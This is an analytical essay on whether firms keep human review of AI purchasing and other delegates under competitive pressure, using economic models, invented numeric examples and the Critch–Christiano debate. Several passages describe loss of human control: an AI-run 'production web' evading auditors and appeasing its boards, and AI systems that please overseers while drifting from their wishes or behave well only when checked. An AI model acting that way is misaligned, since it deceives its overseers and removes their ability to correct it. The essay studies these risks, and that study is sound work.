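# Human Review or Full Autonomy: Competition Between Principals Who Use AI Delegates

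## What it means to review a delegate or let it act alone

An AI delegate is an AI system that makes decisions for a person or an organisation and carries them out, for instance by placing orders, answering letters or changing software. Anyone who hands work to a delegate must choose how closely to watch it. Take two manufacturers with equally good purchasing agents, which compare suppliers, settle prices and place orders. At the first firm, a buyer reads and approves each order before it goes to the supplier. The second firm lets its agent order without approval, within a budget of €200,000 a month, from a list of permitted suppliers and on contracts of no more than a year. Its purchasing manager reads a monthly report. The second firm can place far more orders in a day, but the first has someone who might notice a bad order before it goes out.

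Each firm here is a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf a delegate acts. *Review* means that a human examines a delegate's decision and can stop it before it takes effect, as the buyer can. Under *full autonomy*, the delegate's decisions take effect without a human approving each one. The principal can still set a *mandate*, the goals, limits and budgets within which the delegate acts without asking. The second firm's mandate consists of its budget, supplier list and contract rule. A human at that firm reads about what the delegate did, but nobody looks at an order before it binds the firm.

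The software does not determine whether a human reviews a delegate or lets it act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple task. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, distinguishes authority (which decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them). In those terms, a mandate sets a delegate's authority and review restricts its autonomy. A firm could let its delegate propose million-euro contracts and still have a human sign every one.

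### The range between the two firms

Attempts to grade the space between human and machine control go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for steering undersea machines from a distance, the starting point of the short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Feng and colleagues use five levels, which they name after what remains for the user to do. An operator directs everything, a collaborator shares the work, a consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it, an approver gives consent in risky cases, and an observer watches. For a principal in the position of the two firms, the practical options look like this:

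| Arrangement | What the human sees | When | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One finished order, with item, supplier and price | Before it goes out | The order waits |
| Approval of a plan | The steps the delegate intends to take | Before work begins | Nothing starts |
| Exception-based review | Only the orders that a rule or the delegate marks as risky or unusual | Before those orders go out | Marked orders wait, the rest go out |
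| Delay with a veto | Each order, with a deadline for objecting | Between the decision and its effect | The order goes out |
| Checks of samples | A few past orders in full | After they have taken effect | Nothing changes |
| Limits set in advance | No single order, only her own rules and later the totals | Before the first order and at each report | Every order within the limits goes out |

The last column matters most when the human is busy. A buyer may see the same order on the same screen whether she must approve each action or has a set time to veto it. If she forgets to look, an order that needs approval is delayed, while one that only allows a veto goes through and her firm bears the loss from any mistake in it.

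Approving a plan brings in human judgement earlier, when there is less to judge. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. The agent proposes to survey the literature, read a few works closely, frame questions and then fetch data. The user tells it not to fetch data until she has seen the questions, and the agent rewrites the plan. She has influenced the work before seeing any of its sources. Likewise, a purchasing manager who approves "get three quotes for seals and take the cheapest" has not seen the quotes.

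Exception-based review depends on how actions are flagged. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) list some possible triggers: uncertainty above a threshold, a novel situation, high stakes, and signs that behaviour is drifting over many actions. A bad order that looks ordinary would not trigger review under any of these.

Baum and colleagues make the best case for limits set in advance. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Whenever it declines a meeting it has a decent reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students, whose requests tend to come at short notice, and the head of the group considers mentoring students a central part of her job. Reading each refusal would not have revealed the pattern, and it would have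 removed the point of having a secretary. Baum and colleagues want the principal to write down beforehand the purposes of the delegation, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. She then inspects the logs and revises the document. They regard this as a complement to intervention during the work, and it does rely on the inspections, because without them the document reflects only the principal's first guess about what could go wrong.

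Checking a sample of orders is not review in the strict sense, because the orders have already gone out, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone can still undo them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), distinguishes reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, executing a trade or deleting a database, and calls for stricter controls on the irreversible ones.

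### Who decides in practice

The first firm's buyer can refuse any order, but this may not give her real control over purchasing. With four hundred orders a day, she has little more than a minute for each, whereas the delegate has compared every supplier. If she approves them all because she cannot tell a good order from a bad one, her firm has only *nominal control*, meaning that the principal has the right to decide but in practice the delegate's choice always stands. *Effective control* means that the principal's judgement changes what happens when it differs from the delegate's.

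Economists drew this distinction for human organisations long before AI delegates existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first. One would bring the boss her highest profit, B. Another would suit the subordinate best but bring the boss only αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. At least one project would be very bad for both. Each can make an effort to learn what every project is worth, and the boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

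If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only he knows, she accepts his proposal, since it is worth αB to her on average and a blind choice might land on the disaster. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

The principal always holds the right to decide, but the agent effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. Aghion and Tirole say that she "rubber-stamps" his proposal in those cases, which is the right choice given what she knows.

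In the model, how much effort she puts into informing herself also depends on the subordinate. A small increase in E brings her (1 − αe)B times that increase. When α and e are both 0.5, 1 − αe is 0.75, and when both are 0.9, it is 0.19. The more capable the subordinate and the closer his interests are to hers, the less she gains by informing herself and the more often he decides. Overload has a similar effect, because a boss with many subordinates must spread her attention among them.

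Urgency weakens the boss further. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can begin to investigate only when the proposal arrives, while delay uses up the limited time in which the project has value. Ignoring interest, she should approve without checking if α/(1 − α) is at least as large as hT, where α is the average value of the subordinate's choice as a share of the best one, h is the rate at which she would find the answer at the outset, and T is how long the opportunity lasts. If α is 90% and she would find the answer at a rate of once an hour, checking is worthwhile only for opportunities that last more than nine hours. If α is 99%, they must last more than ninety-nine hours. The same calculation applies to a delay during which she can veto the action, so a price that a supplier holds for ten minutes leaves too little time for a useful delay.

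Still, the right to refuse has some value even to a boss who knows nothing. If the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can withhold approval until he shows that his project would not lose her money. The buyer could likewise demand a safety certificate for every seal. Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate goes ahead and the boss may stop him later at a cost. She then lets a mistake stand unless she would gain more than that cost by stopping it.

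They also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a boss understands a proposal but leaves it alone because the matter is small and she wants a reputation for not meddling. This makes control hard to measure from outside. A buyer who approves 99% of orders may agree with them, may be forbearing, or may not understand them, and the same is true of a programmer who approves the commands of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. Counting refusals is also unreliable because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

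Parts of the theory fit AI delegates badly. The subordinate in the model admits when he does not know something, but an AI delegate can be confident and wrong, so its proposals are worth less than the boss supposes and checking them is worth more. Interference also discourages a human subordinate from gathering information, which is one of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for giving up formal authority. It is hard to see why interference would have the same effect on software.

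Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an employee working beside an AI system that finds the right answer with some probability at no extra cost. As that probability rises, the employee works less, whichever of them has the final say. They describe the danger as people "fall[ing] asleep at the wheel". In a simple version, where the employee's preferred choice is also best for the firm, the firm earns B without AI. It earns 0.75B if the AI has the final say and finds the answer half the time, and earns B again only if the AI is perfect. These figures come from an assumed cost of effort, not data from real firms, and the paper also shows that better AI always raises the firm's earnings if the employee's effort responds weakly enough. The result is still a concern for human review, because the person approving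 an AI's work is usually an employee in this position.

Real authority can also go to people outside the pair. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off, and that the vendor's training limits what the system will recommend. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) places the power with whoever sets an agent's objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. At the second firm, that may be the purchasing manager who wrote the mandate or, just as easily, a contractor who filled in the settings.

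### A delegate that tries to do what its principal wants

Much of the worry about lost control in economics comes from subordinates who want something other than what the boss wants. One might hope to build AI delegates without that defect. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual definition of this goal, which is that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He called this property *intent alignment* in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research.

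The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants. An aligned delegate may also misread an instruction or miss a side effect. It may even build a misaligned system while trying to build an aligned one, which matters once delegates hand work to other delegates.

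A purchasing agent that buys the cheapest seals because it believes the firm cares most about price is intent-aligned, even if the firm would gladly have paid more for seals that last. Christiano expects an aligned system to ask when a decision is important and it is unsure what its principal wants, and to weigh that against the annoyance of being asked. It can also misjudge when to ask. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, since neither "trying" nor "what H wants" has a settled meaning for a machine.

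In the earlier model, intent alignment brings α close to 1 but does not directly change e. It removes one reason for review, the delegate's private agenda, but not the other, its mistakes. Because the principal also gains less from checking an aligned delegate, they may well check less.

### Four positions and where they part

Views differ on what happens when principals who review their delegates compete with principals who do not. The first is that competition ends real review, because those who wait for a human lose to rivals acting at *machine speed*, a pace of decisions too fast for a human to examine each one, until human control is only nominal. The second is that review lasts wherever it is profitable, because a firm that catches expensive mistakes will outdo one that makes them faster. The third is that principals with aligned delegates stay in charge without review, because their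 delegates can pursue their goals as ably as rivals' delegates pursue theirs. This is close to what alignment researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. The fourth is that a *legal floor*, a minimum of human review that binds all competitors, can preserve review because no competitor gains an advantage by dropping it.

Much of the disagreement between the first two views is about how much review costs and how many errors it catches. If one order in a hundred contains a mistake costing €10,000, and the buyer catches half of these, review saves €50 an order on average. If her time and the delay cost €20 an order, review is worthwhile, and the second view looks right for this firm. If she catches only one mistake in ten, review saves €10 an order and the firm loses €10. A faster rival can also make review unprofitable by raising the cost of delay. Both views could therefore be right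 in different trades.

Whether the firm keeps review also depends on who bears the losses. If the faulty seals mostly damage other people's property and the firm pays only a tenth of the bill, review at the better catch rate still saves €50 an order in total but saves the firm only €5. The firm will therefore drop a check that is worth keeping. The case for a legal minimum level of review is strongest here, provided the required review catches errors.

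The third view raises the question of what being in charge requires, which no figure can settle. Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical tradition in which the test is whether a system would have behaved differently if the relevant human's reasons had been different. An aligned delegate at the second firm could pass this test without any review, because it would buy other seals if it learned that the firm wanted them. Effective control also requires the principal to have its own judgement about what the delegate does. In a month when the delegate has misread the firm and nobody has looked at an order, the principal has no such judgement that could change what the delegate does.

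## The view that competition ends real review

Suppose the two purchasing firms want the same batch of seals, which a supplier is selling at a discount to whoever accepts first. The second firm's agent accepts within seconds. The first firm's agent finds the offer just as quickly, but its order needs approval from the buyer, who is on the phone, and the seals are gone by the time she opens it. She would have approved the order, so her firm lost the batch only because the order had to wait for her review.

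According to the view that competition ends real review, losses like this add up until the first firm either stops reviewing or shrinks, even if nobody at the firm wants to give up control.

### The cost of consulting a human

Aghion and Tirole's calculation for urgent projects showed that the better a delegate decides, the less its principal gains by delaying decisions in order to check them. Once delegates are good enough, a competitor whose delegate never needs approval has an advantage wherever speed matters. Firms that trade securities by algorithm already have this kind of advantage, although their programs choose only among a narrow range of actions.

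*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, extends the argument to whole economies and armies. Managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind rivals who accept it. When they try to keep up their oversight, they find that business now moves too fast for them to follow. Replacing them with AI then seems inevitable, since any firm that holds out faces an immediate economic loss. Governments face the same pressure, because an army without AI could not match one that has it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, that end with humans losing effective control even though no AI system seized it.

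Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms which keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. They give reasons beyond speed. A person needs years of training and can't be copied, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing it uses, and the system works without rest. An employer must also pay human staff a minimum wage, contribute to their social security and meet safety standards, while few equivalent rules apply to AI systems. To double its orders, the first purchasing firm must find, train and pay a second buyer. The second firm only needs more computing, and investors who want fast growth will prefer the second firm.

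The argument in this form gives the direction of competition's effect on review, but it includes no estimate of how much business a firm loses by reviewing. The conclusion depends heavily on that amount.

### Two firms with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two firms each receive a stream of opportunities, and a good decision on one of them is worth 1. Their delegates decide badly 2% of the time, and each bad decision costs 10. Review catches 80% of the bad decisions, in which case the firm lets the opportunity go and neither gains nor loses. Review also costs 0.05 per opportunity in staff time. On average, each opportunity brings in:

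Without review: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78

With review: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.05 = 0.89

A firm with no competitors would therefore review. Now suppose that when one firm reviews and the other does not, the slower firm loses a share *s* of its opportunities to the faster one. The reviewer then earns 0.89(1 − *s*) and its rival 0.78(1 + *s*). If both review, or neither does, they are equally fast and nobody loses business. With *s* at 20%, a firm's earnings are:

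| | Rival reviews | Rival does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Firm does not review | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by dropping review. The rival faces the same figures, so both drop it and earn 0.78 each, although each would have earned 0.89 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than they could have been.

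The dilemma disappears with a smaller *s*. If its rival does not review, a firm still does better by reviewing as long as 0.89(1 − *s*) is more than 0.78, which holds when *s* is below about 12.4%. If its rival does review, the firm does better by dropping review only if 0.78(1 + *s*) is more than 0.89, which requires *s* to be above about 14.1%. Both firms therefore review when *s* is below 12.4%, and neither does when it is above 14.1%.

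Between the two thresholds, each firm does best by copying the other, so there are two possible outcomes: both firms review, or neither does. Both outcomes are stable because neither firm gains by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, so a widespread belief that review is doomed could come true by persuading each firm that its rival is about to abandon it.

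A firm might keep reviewing on principle even when *s* is 20%. Kulveit and colleagues predict that those who give in to such pressures will eventually displace those who resist, and the example shows how this could happen. If each firm's opportunities grow in proportion to its earnings, the rival will be about three times as large as the principled firm after five rounds and about six times as large after ten. Review then disappears from most of the market, even though the principled firm never stops reviewing.

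With more than two firms, dropping review is more tempting, but the market can also end up divided between firms that review and firms that don't. Suppose there are eleven firms, and their delegates can handle any amount of extra work. Each firm that reviews loses a share *s* of its opportunities, which the firms that don't review divide equally. The first firm to drop review takes business from the ten others, so it gains if *s* is above about 1.4%. Each firm that follows has to share a smaller pool of lost business. When *s* is 5%, four firms end up without review and seven keep it, and all of them earn about 0.85. The last reviewer drops review only when *s* passes 12.4%, so in this example competition ends review at every firm only where speed matters a good deal.

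### When review is weaker or mistakes are cheaper

The thresholds also depend on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Earnings without review | Earnings with review | A lone reviewer gives up when *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.89 | 12.4% |
| Half of each loss falls on outsiders | 0.88 | 0.91 | 3.3% |
| The delegate decides badly 1% of the time | 0.89 | 0.92 | 3.3% |
| Review catches 50% of bad decisions | 0.78 | 0.83 | 6.0% |
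| Review catches 13.6% of bad decisions | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0% |

A firm has less reason to review when others bear part of its losses, as with the faulty seals that damage other people's property. If others bear half, losing a little over 3% of its business to a rival is enough to make the firm give up review.

In the row with the 13.6% catch rate, even a monopolist would drop review, because it prevents losses of 0.027 per opportunity and costs 0.05. That catch rate comes from the evidence on human reviewers discussed later. With these costs, reviewers must catch at least a quarter of the bad decisions for review to be worthwhile.

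If delegates make bad decisions less than about 0.6% of the time, even reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes cost more than they save. Firms that drop review then earn more, and they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. People who hold the competitive view still count the end of review as a loss, because they care about who controls the decisions as well as what the decisions earn.

### Other models of the choice to delegate

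In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma that arises without a faster rival. Individual users choose among five policies, ranging from working through the AI's reasoning to accepting its output by default. After each use, they may change policy depending on how competent the system seems, how noticeable its errors are, and how much effort checking takes. Because the output is fluent and usually right, users who mainly want to produce a lot are slow to discover mistakes and drift towards accepting everything, a state Hila calls throughput lock-in. Each of them may be acting sensibly, but when many people do this without common norms, shared standards of knowledge decline. More careful users can settle into checking whatever matters most, and Hila argues that institutional norms could bring others to do the same. The model of how individuals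 change policy is schematic, with no probabilities estimated from real users, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not how common it would be.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about a whole economy. It argues that competitive markets systematically under-price verification, the work of checking what AI systems have done. The economy can then become either an "Augmented Economy" or a "Hollow Economy", depending on whether people's capacity to verify keeps up with what AI systems can do. Similarly, in the middle range of the two-firm example, the same market could end up in either of two stable states.

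Delegation can also spread for reasons other than speed. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review experiments on a game in which a group must jointly reach a target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when the players chose or programmed an agent to play for them. In an evolutionary model of the game, where strategies that earn more spread, choosing a ready-made agent was the most successful strategy in the long run. A likely reason is that the agent commits its principal in advance, so a player who sees others contributing too little cannot cut his own contribution in anger. If so, part of the benefit of delegating came from keeping the human out during the game.

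The players did not all benefit equally, however, and most said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which people became more likely to cheat when they delegated, and preferred agents that would be dishonest for them without being explicitly told to. These results suggest that people can earn more by delegating even when most of them dislike it. They are more relevant to full autonomy than to review, because they mainly compare playing for oneself with handing the game over.

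### Why lost review might not come back

In the two-firm example, a firm that has dropped review can start again whenever conditions improve. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that real organisations could. They describe *self-reinforcing dependence*, in which AI systems first write emails and handle routine administration, then run projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains too large for any human to follow. As AI speeds up work, a firm needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive to consider. They compare this to shutting down the power grid.

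Skills may begin to disappear before the software that would replace them arrives, which Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. If a firm expects software to take over purchasing within five years, it has little reason to train young buyers now, and young people have little reason to become buyers. When the software arrives, fewer people can check it, which makes full autonomy look like the only practical choice.

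Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), that supervising an agent also makes people worse at supervising. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. People who supervise AI agents must also read long records of what the agents did and answer repeated requests for approval, which they eventually stop reading closely. Beginners may never learn enough to judge an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues add that users' feedback is often used for further training, so careless approvals could shape later systems.

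This would make the two-firm example less stable over time. Suppose that years of approving orders reduce the share of bad decisions that reviewers catch from 80% to 50%. The loss of business that a firm can bear when it alone reviews then falls from 12.4% to 6.0%, and if the catch rate drops below 25%, review is no longer worth its cost. A firm could therefore start with review that is well worth its cost and later give it up, even though its market has become no faster.

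Much of the evidence for this decline comes from older kinds of automation and from people using chatbots, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. They think firms can counteract the decline by training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, giving them practice in the underlying work, and designing agents that pause at important moments. These measures could keep the catch rate high, but most take time or money, which a firm losing business to faster rivals will be reluctant to spend.

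Kulveit and colleagues argue that the danger extends beyond any single firm. In their view, economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and officials. If AI does the work, that need weakens, and voting and consumer choice must do more to keep institutions on people's side. But firms that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit to influence the law and public opinion, so economic pressure also weakens the institutions that might have resisted it. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to slow this process, which they do not claim is certain, but say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

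### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a March 2021 post by Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former algorithmic stock trader, describes where the process might end. In Critch's story, software companies sell management assistants that study a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and firms that do not automate begin to fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that can operate without any outside company.

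These firms switch to digital currencies to avoid waiting for human-run banks, and auditors can no longer see much of the firms' activity. The firms' goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that they harm anyone. Their board members cannot tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure that the firms are pursuing some other goal, everyone depends on them and nobody can stop them. Eventually the firms use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and air that people need to survive.

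Critch then changes the details. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate too, and governments demand regular reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract business and grow rich, and stricter countries must follow them or lose importance. His main point is that all three versions end the same way. He uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he soon catches up, and it matters little who is in front.

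If review is disappearing through a process like this, persuading one firm to keep its buyers will do little, because its rivals will take the business. Critch concludes that making individual AI systems safe is valuable but not enough, and that people must also reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. His story does not show that the pressure would be strong enough to produce this ending, and the two-firm example suggests that in some markets it would not be.

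### Christiano's reply

In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano objected that competition alone could not turn firms against their owners if their AI systems were intent-aligned. He agreed that an aligned firm would be fully automated, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but said it would do so in order to use the proceeds for its shareholders. Competition rewards production whatever the reason for it, so firms don't need to value production for its own sake. If the firms in the story come to do so, Christiano argued, someone has built misaligned systems, which is the problem alignment research already tries to solve.

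He also thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. A firm that sets aside enough for its owners to live well falls only slightly behind one that reinvests everything. If food and oxygen were running out, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to build factories. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not just explain to the board where things were heading. He thought competition could do harm through war or a race to claim resources in space, and that people and their aligned machines would want treaties to prevent this.

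Critch's answer was that by then the board would have told the automated chief executive to stop consulting it. In his scenario, the two meet regularly at first, which keeps the system closer to what the board wants. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down and asks for fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they fail to agree on it, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

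Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. A system that is almost perfectly aligned may still go badly wrong over a very large number of decisions, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He accepted that providing for humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when firms that care only about gaining resources could quickly overtake firms that care about other things.

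Christiano disputed that the chief executive in this account was aligned. He considered a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a standard example of misalignment, as is one that serves its owner only when the owner checks on it every day. He agreed that aligned systems would not automatically succeed in bargaining with one another. Another commenter argued that a few powerful governments, warned by aligned advisers, could force a slowdown and would be few enough to negotiate one. Critch remained worried and estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out this century.

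Critch thinks that board meetings are part of what keeps an aligned system aligned, so competition that removes them also makes the system less aligned. Christiano thinks that a properly aligned system would keep serving its board between meetings and would bring up anything the board needed to know. If Christiano is right, boards could stop approving decisions one by one and still get what they want. If Critch is right, when the first purchasing firm joins the race and gives up its buyer's approval, its agent also stops learning what the firm wants.

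## The view that review survives because it pays

The competitive view holds only if the first purchasing firm loses more by waiting for its buyer than it would lose through bad orders. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that careless use of AI usually costs a firm more than care does. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy greatly but took decades. They expect firms to keep control of AI mainly for commercial reasons, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

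They accept that computers are much faster than people and that a human can add almost nothing to a chess program, but they think most work does not call for fast reactions. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools, and human operators keep control of the whole. A firm choosing next year's supplier gains little by choosing in a second. If most contests are like this, a firm that reviews loses only a small share of its business, and both firms in the earlier two-firm example keep reviewing.

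Mistakes also slow the spread of unsupervised AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, which looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on unimportant work before they trust it with anything that matters. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), a later paper they co-authored proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind. A purchasing agent that usually orders well but occasionally orders ten thousand seals instead of ten is accurate on average, but no firm would want to leave it unsupervised.

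### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most settings a buyer who approves every order will either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. So far they agree with the competitive view, but they treat approval of every action as one extreme among many forms of human control. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also look beyond step-by-step approval to auditing afterwards, monitoring while the agent works, and steering it.

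Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods from engineering and computer security. Applied to a purchasing agent, a fail-safe would stop it from ordering if it lost its connection to the price list. A circuit breaker would halt all orders once hourly spending passed a set amount. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent could log in to the suppliers' websites but not to the payroll system. The firm could also insist on contracts it can cancel within a day, and have a simpler and more reliable program pass doubtful orders to the buyer.

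Most of these methods let ordinary orders go out without a person seeing them. People set the thresholds, learn when one is tripped and decide what happens next, so the remaining review is mostly of exceptions and takes place within a mandate. Whether this is effective control depends on whether the thresholds catch the orders the firm would have refused.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human jobs will consist of this kind of work, much as factory workers now watch over assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. They admit that firms will always be tempted to remove the remaining human steps, but they expect the added risk to hold firms back. The risk will deter a firm only if the firm itself suffers the loss, and suffers it soon enough to learn from it.

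### What a bad decision costs the firm

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which reportedly deployed its cars cautiously, has the best safety outcomes and has done well commercially. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell the unit. They believe that safety was part of the reason for these results.

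A handful of companies is a small sample, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the market did not punish Cruise on its own. Waymo's success suggests that careful engineering and gradual deployment are good for business, which is good evidence for control in the broad sense. It is much weaker evidence for a human who can stop individual decisions, because nobody approves each turn before a Waymo car makes it.

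Liability can give a firm a reason to check when the market alone does not. The firm that paid only a tenth of the bill for its faulty seals had reason to drop a worthwhile check, and it would keep the check if courts made it pay in full. But a court cannot take more than the firm has. A company with assets of €1 million has little more to lose from causing €50 million of damage than from causing €1 million.

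An insurer that covers the full €50 million does have to worry about the rest, so it has a reason to ask how the firm checks its orders and to charge more if the checks are poor. Insurance can also help firms learn from disasters they have not had. Suppose that dropping review saves money every year but brings a 1% annual chance of a mistake that ruins the firm. After twenty years, about 82% of the firms that dropped review would still be trading, with lower costs than their careful rivals and no experience of such a mistake. An insurer with several hundred such customers would see a few ruinous claims every year and could price the risk. But it would not value human control for its own sake, and would offer its discount for an automatic check if that prevented more losses than a human buyer did.

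Customers' trust could also give firms a reason to keep review. Tomašev and colleagues note that people quickly withdraw their trust in automation after an unexpected error, and that monitoring an AI delegate closely enough for high-consequence work may cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper. A firm could therefore win customers by promising that a person checks its work. But customers can rarely see how well that person checks, so a firm whose buyer approves everything in a few seconds can make the same promise.

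### When having to ask is an advantage

A delegate that must get its principal's approval may negotiate a better price because of that requirement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government whose negotiators can agree to anything will find it hard to refuse a concession. If a law limits what they may concede, and the legislature will not meet in time to change it, the other side can see that pressing them is useless. This works only if the other side knows about the limit and believes it is real. Schelling also warned that a negotiator who limits his own concessions too strictly may demand more than the other side can give, which prevents a deal.

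Suppose the first purchasing firm wants a custom-made press. It would pay up to €100,000, and the press costs the supplier €60,000 to make. If the firm's agent can sign at any price, assume the two sides split the difference and settle on €80,000. Now suppose the agent can sign only up to €70,000, and anything higher needs approval from a committee that meets in a month. The supplier's workshop is idle, and a month's wait would cost it €15,000. If it accepts €70,000 today, it makes €10,000. If it waits and gets €80,000, it makes €20,000 less the €15,000 cost of waiting, or €5,000. It therefore accepts €70,000, and the approval step saves the firm €10,000.

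The result changes if another buyer offers €72,000 through an agent that can sign at once, because the supplier takes that offer. The first firm loses a press that it valued at €100,000 and could have bought for €80,000, so the approval step costs it €20,000. Since the step gains the firm €10,000 when there is no rival buyer and loses it €20,000 when there is one, it pays on average as long as fewer than one supplier in three has a rival buyer. Letting the agent pay more whenever a supplier mentions another buyer would not solve the problem, because every supplier would then mention one.

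AI delegates may make rival buyers more common. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to request and compare many quotes at once, far more easily than a human could. Each supplier would then hear from more buyers.

The saving in the first case also comes from the price limit, which a mandate can provide too. A fully autonomous agent that could not go above €70,000 would get the same price. The committee is useful when the limit is wrong. If the press costs €75,000 to make, the autonomous agent can never buy it, but a supplier that can wait may still reach a deal with the committee.

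Other economists have shown that handing a decision over completely can be an advantage too. John Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who leave decisions to managers and choose what to reward them for. Take two firms that sell the same product, which costs €10 a unit to make. The price is €100 minus the total number of units that they sell. If both managers simply maximise profit, each firm sells 30 units and earns €900. Suppose now that one owner gives her manager an extra €18 of credit for each unit sold. He will flood the market, and his rival's best response is to cut back. The rewarded manager sells 42 units and the other 24. The owners' profits, before any pay to the managers, are:

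| | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager also gets credit for sales |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's manager maximises profit | €900 | €576 |
| Firm's manager also gets credit for sales | €1,008 | €648 |

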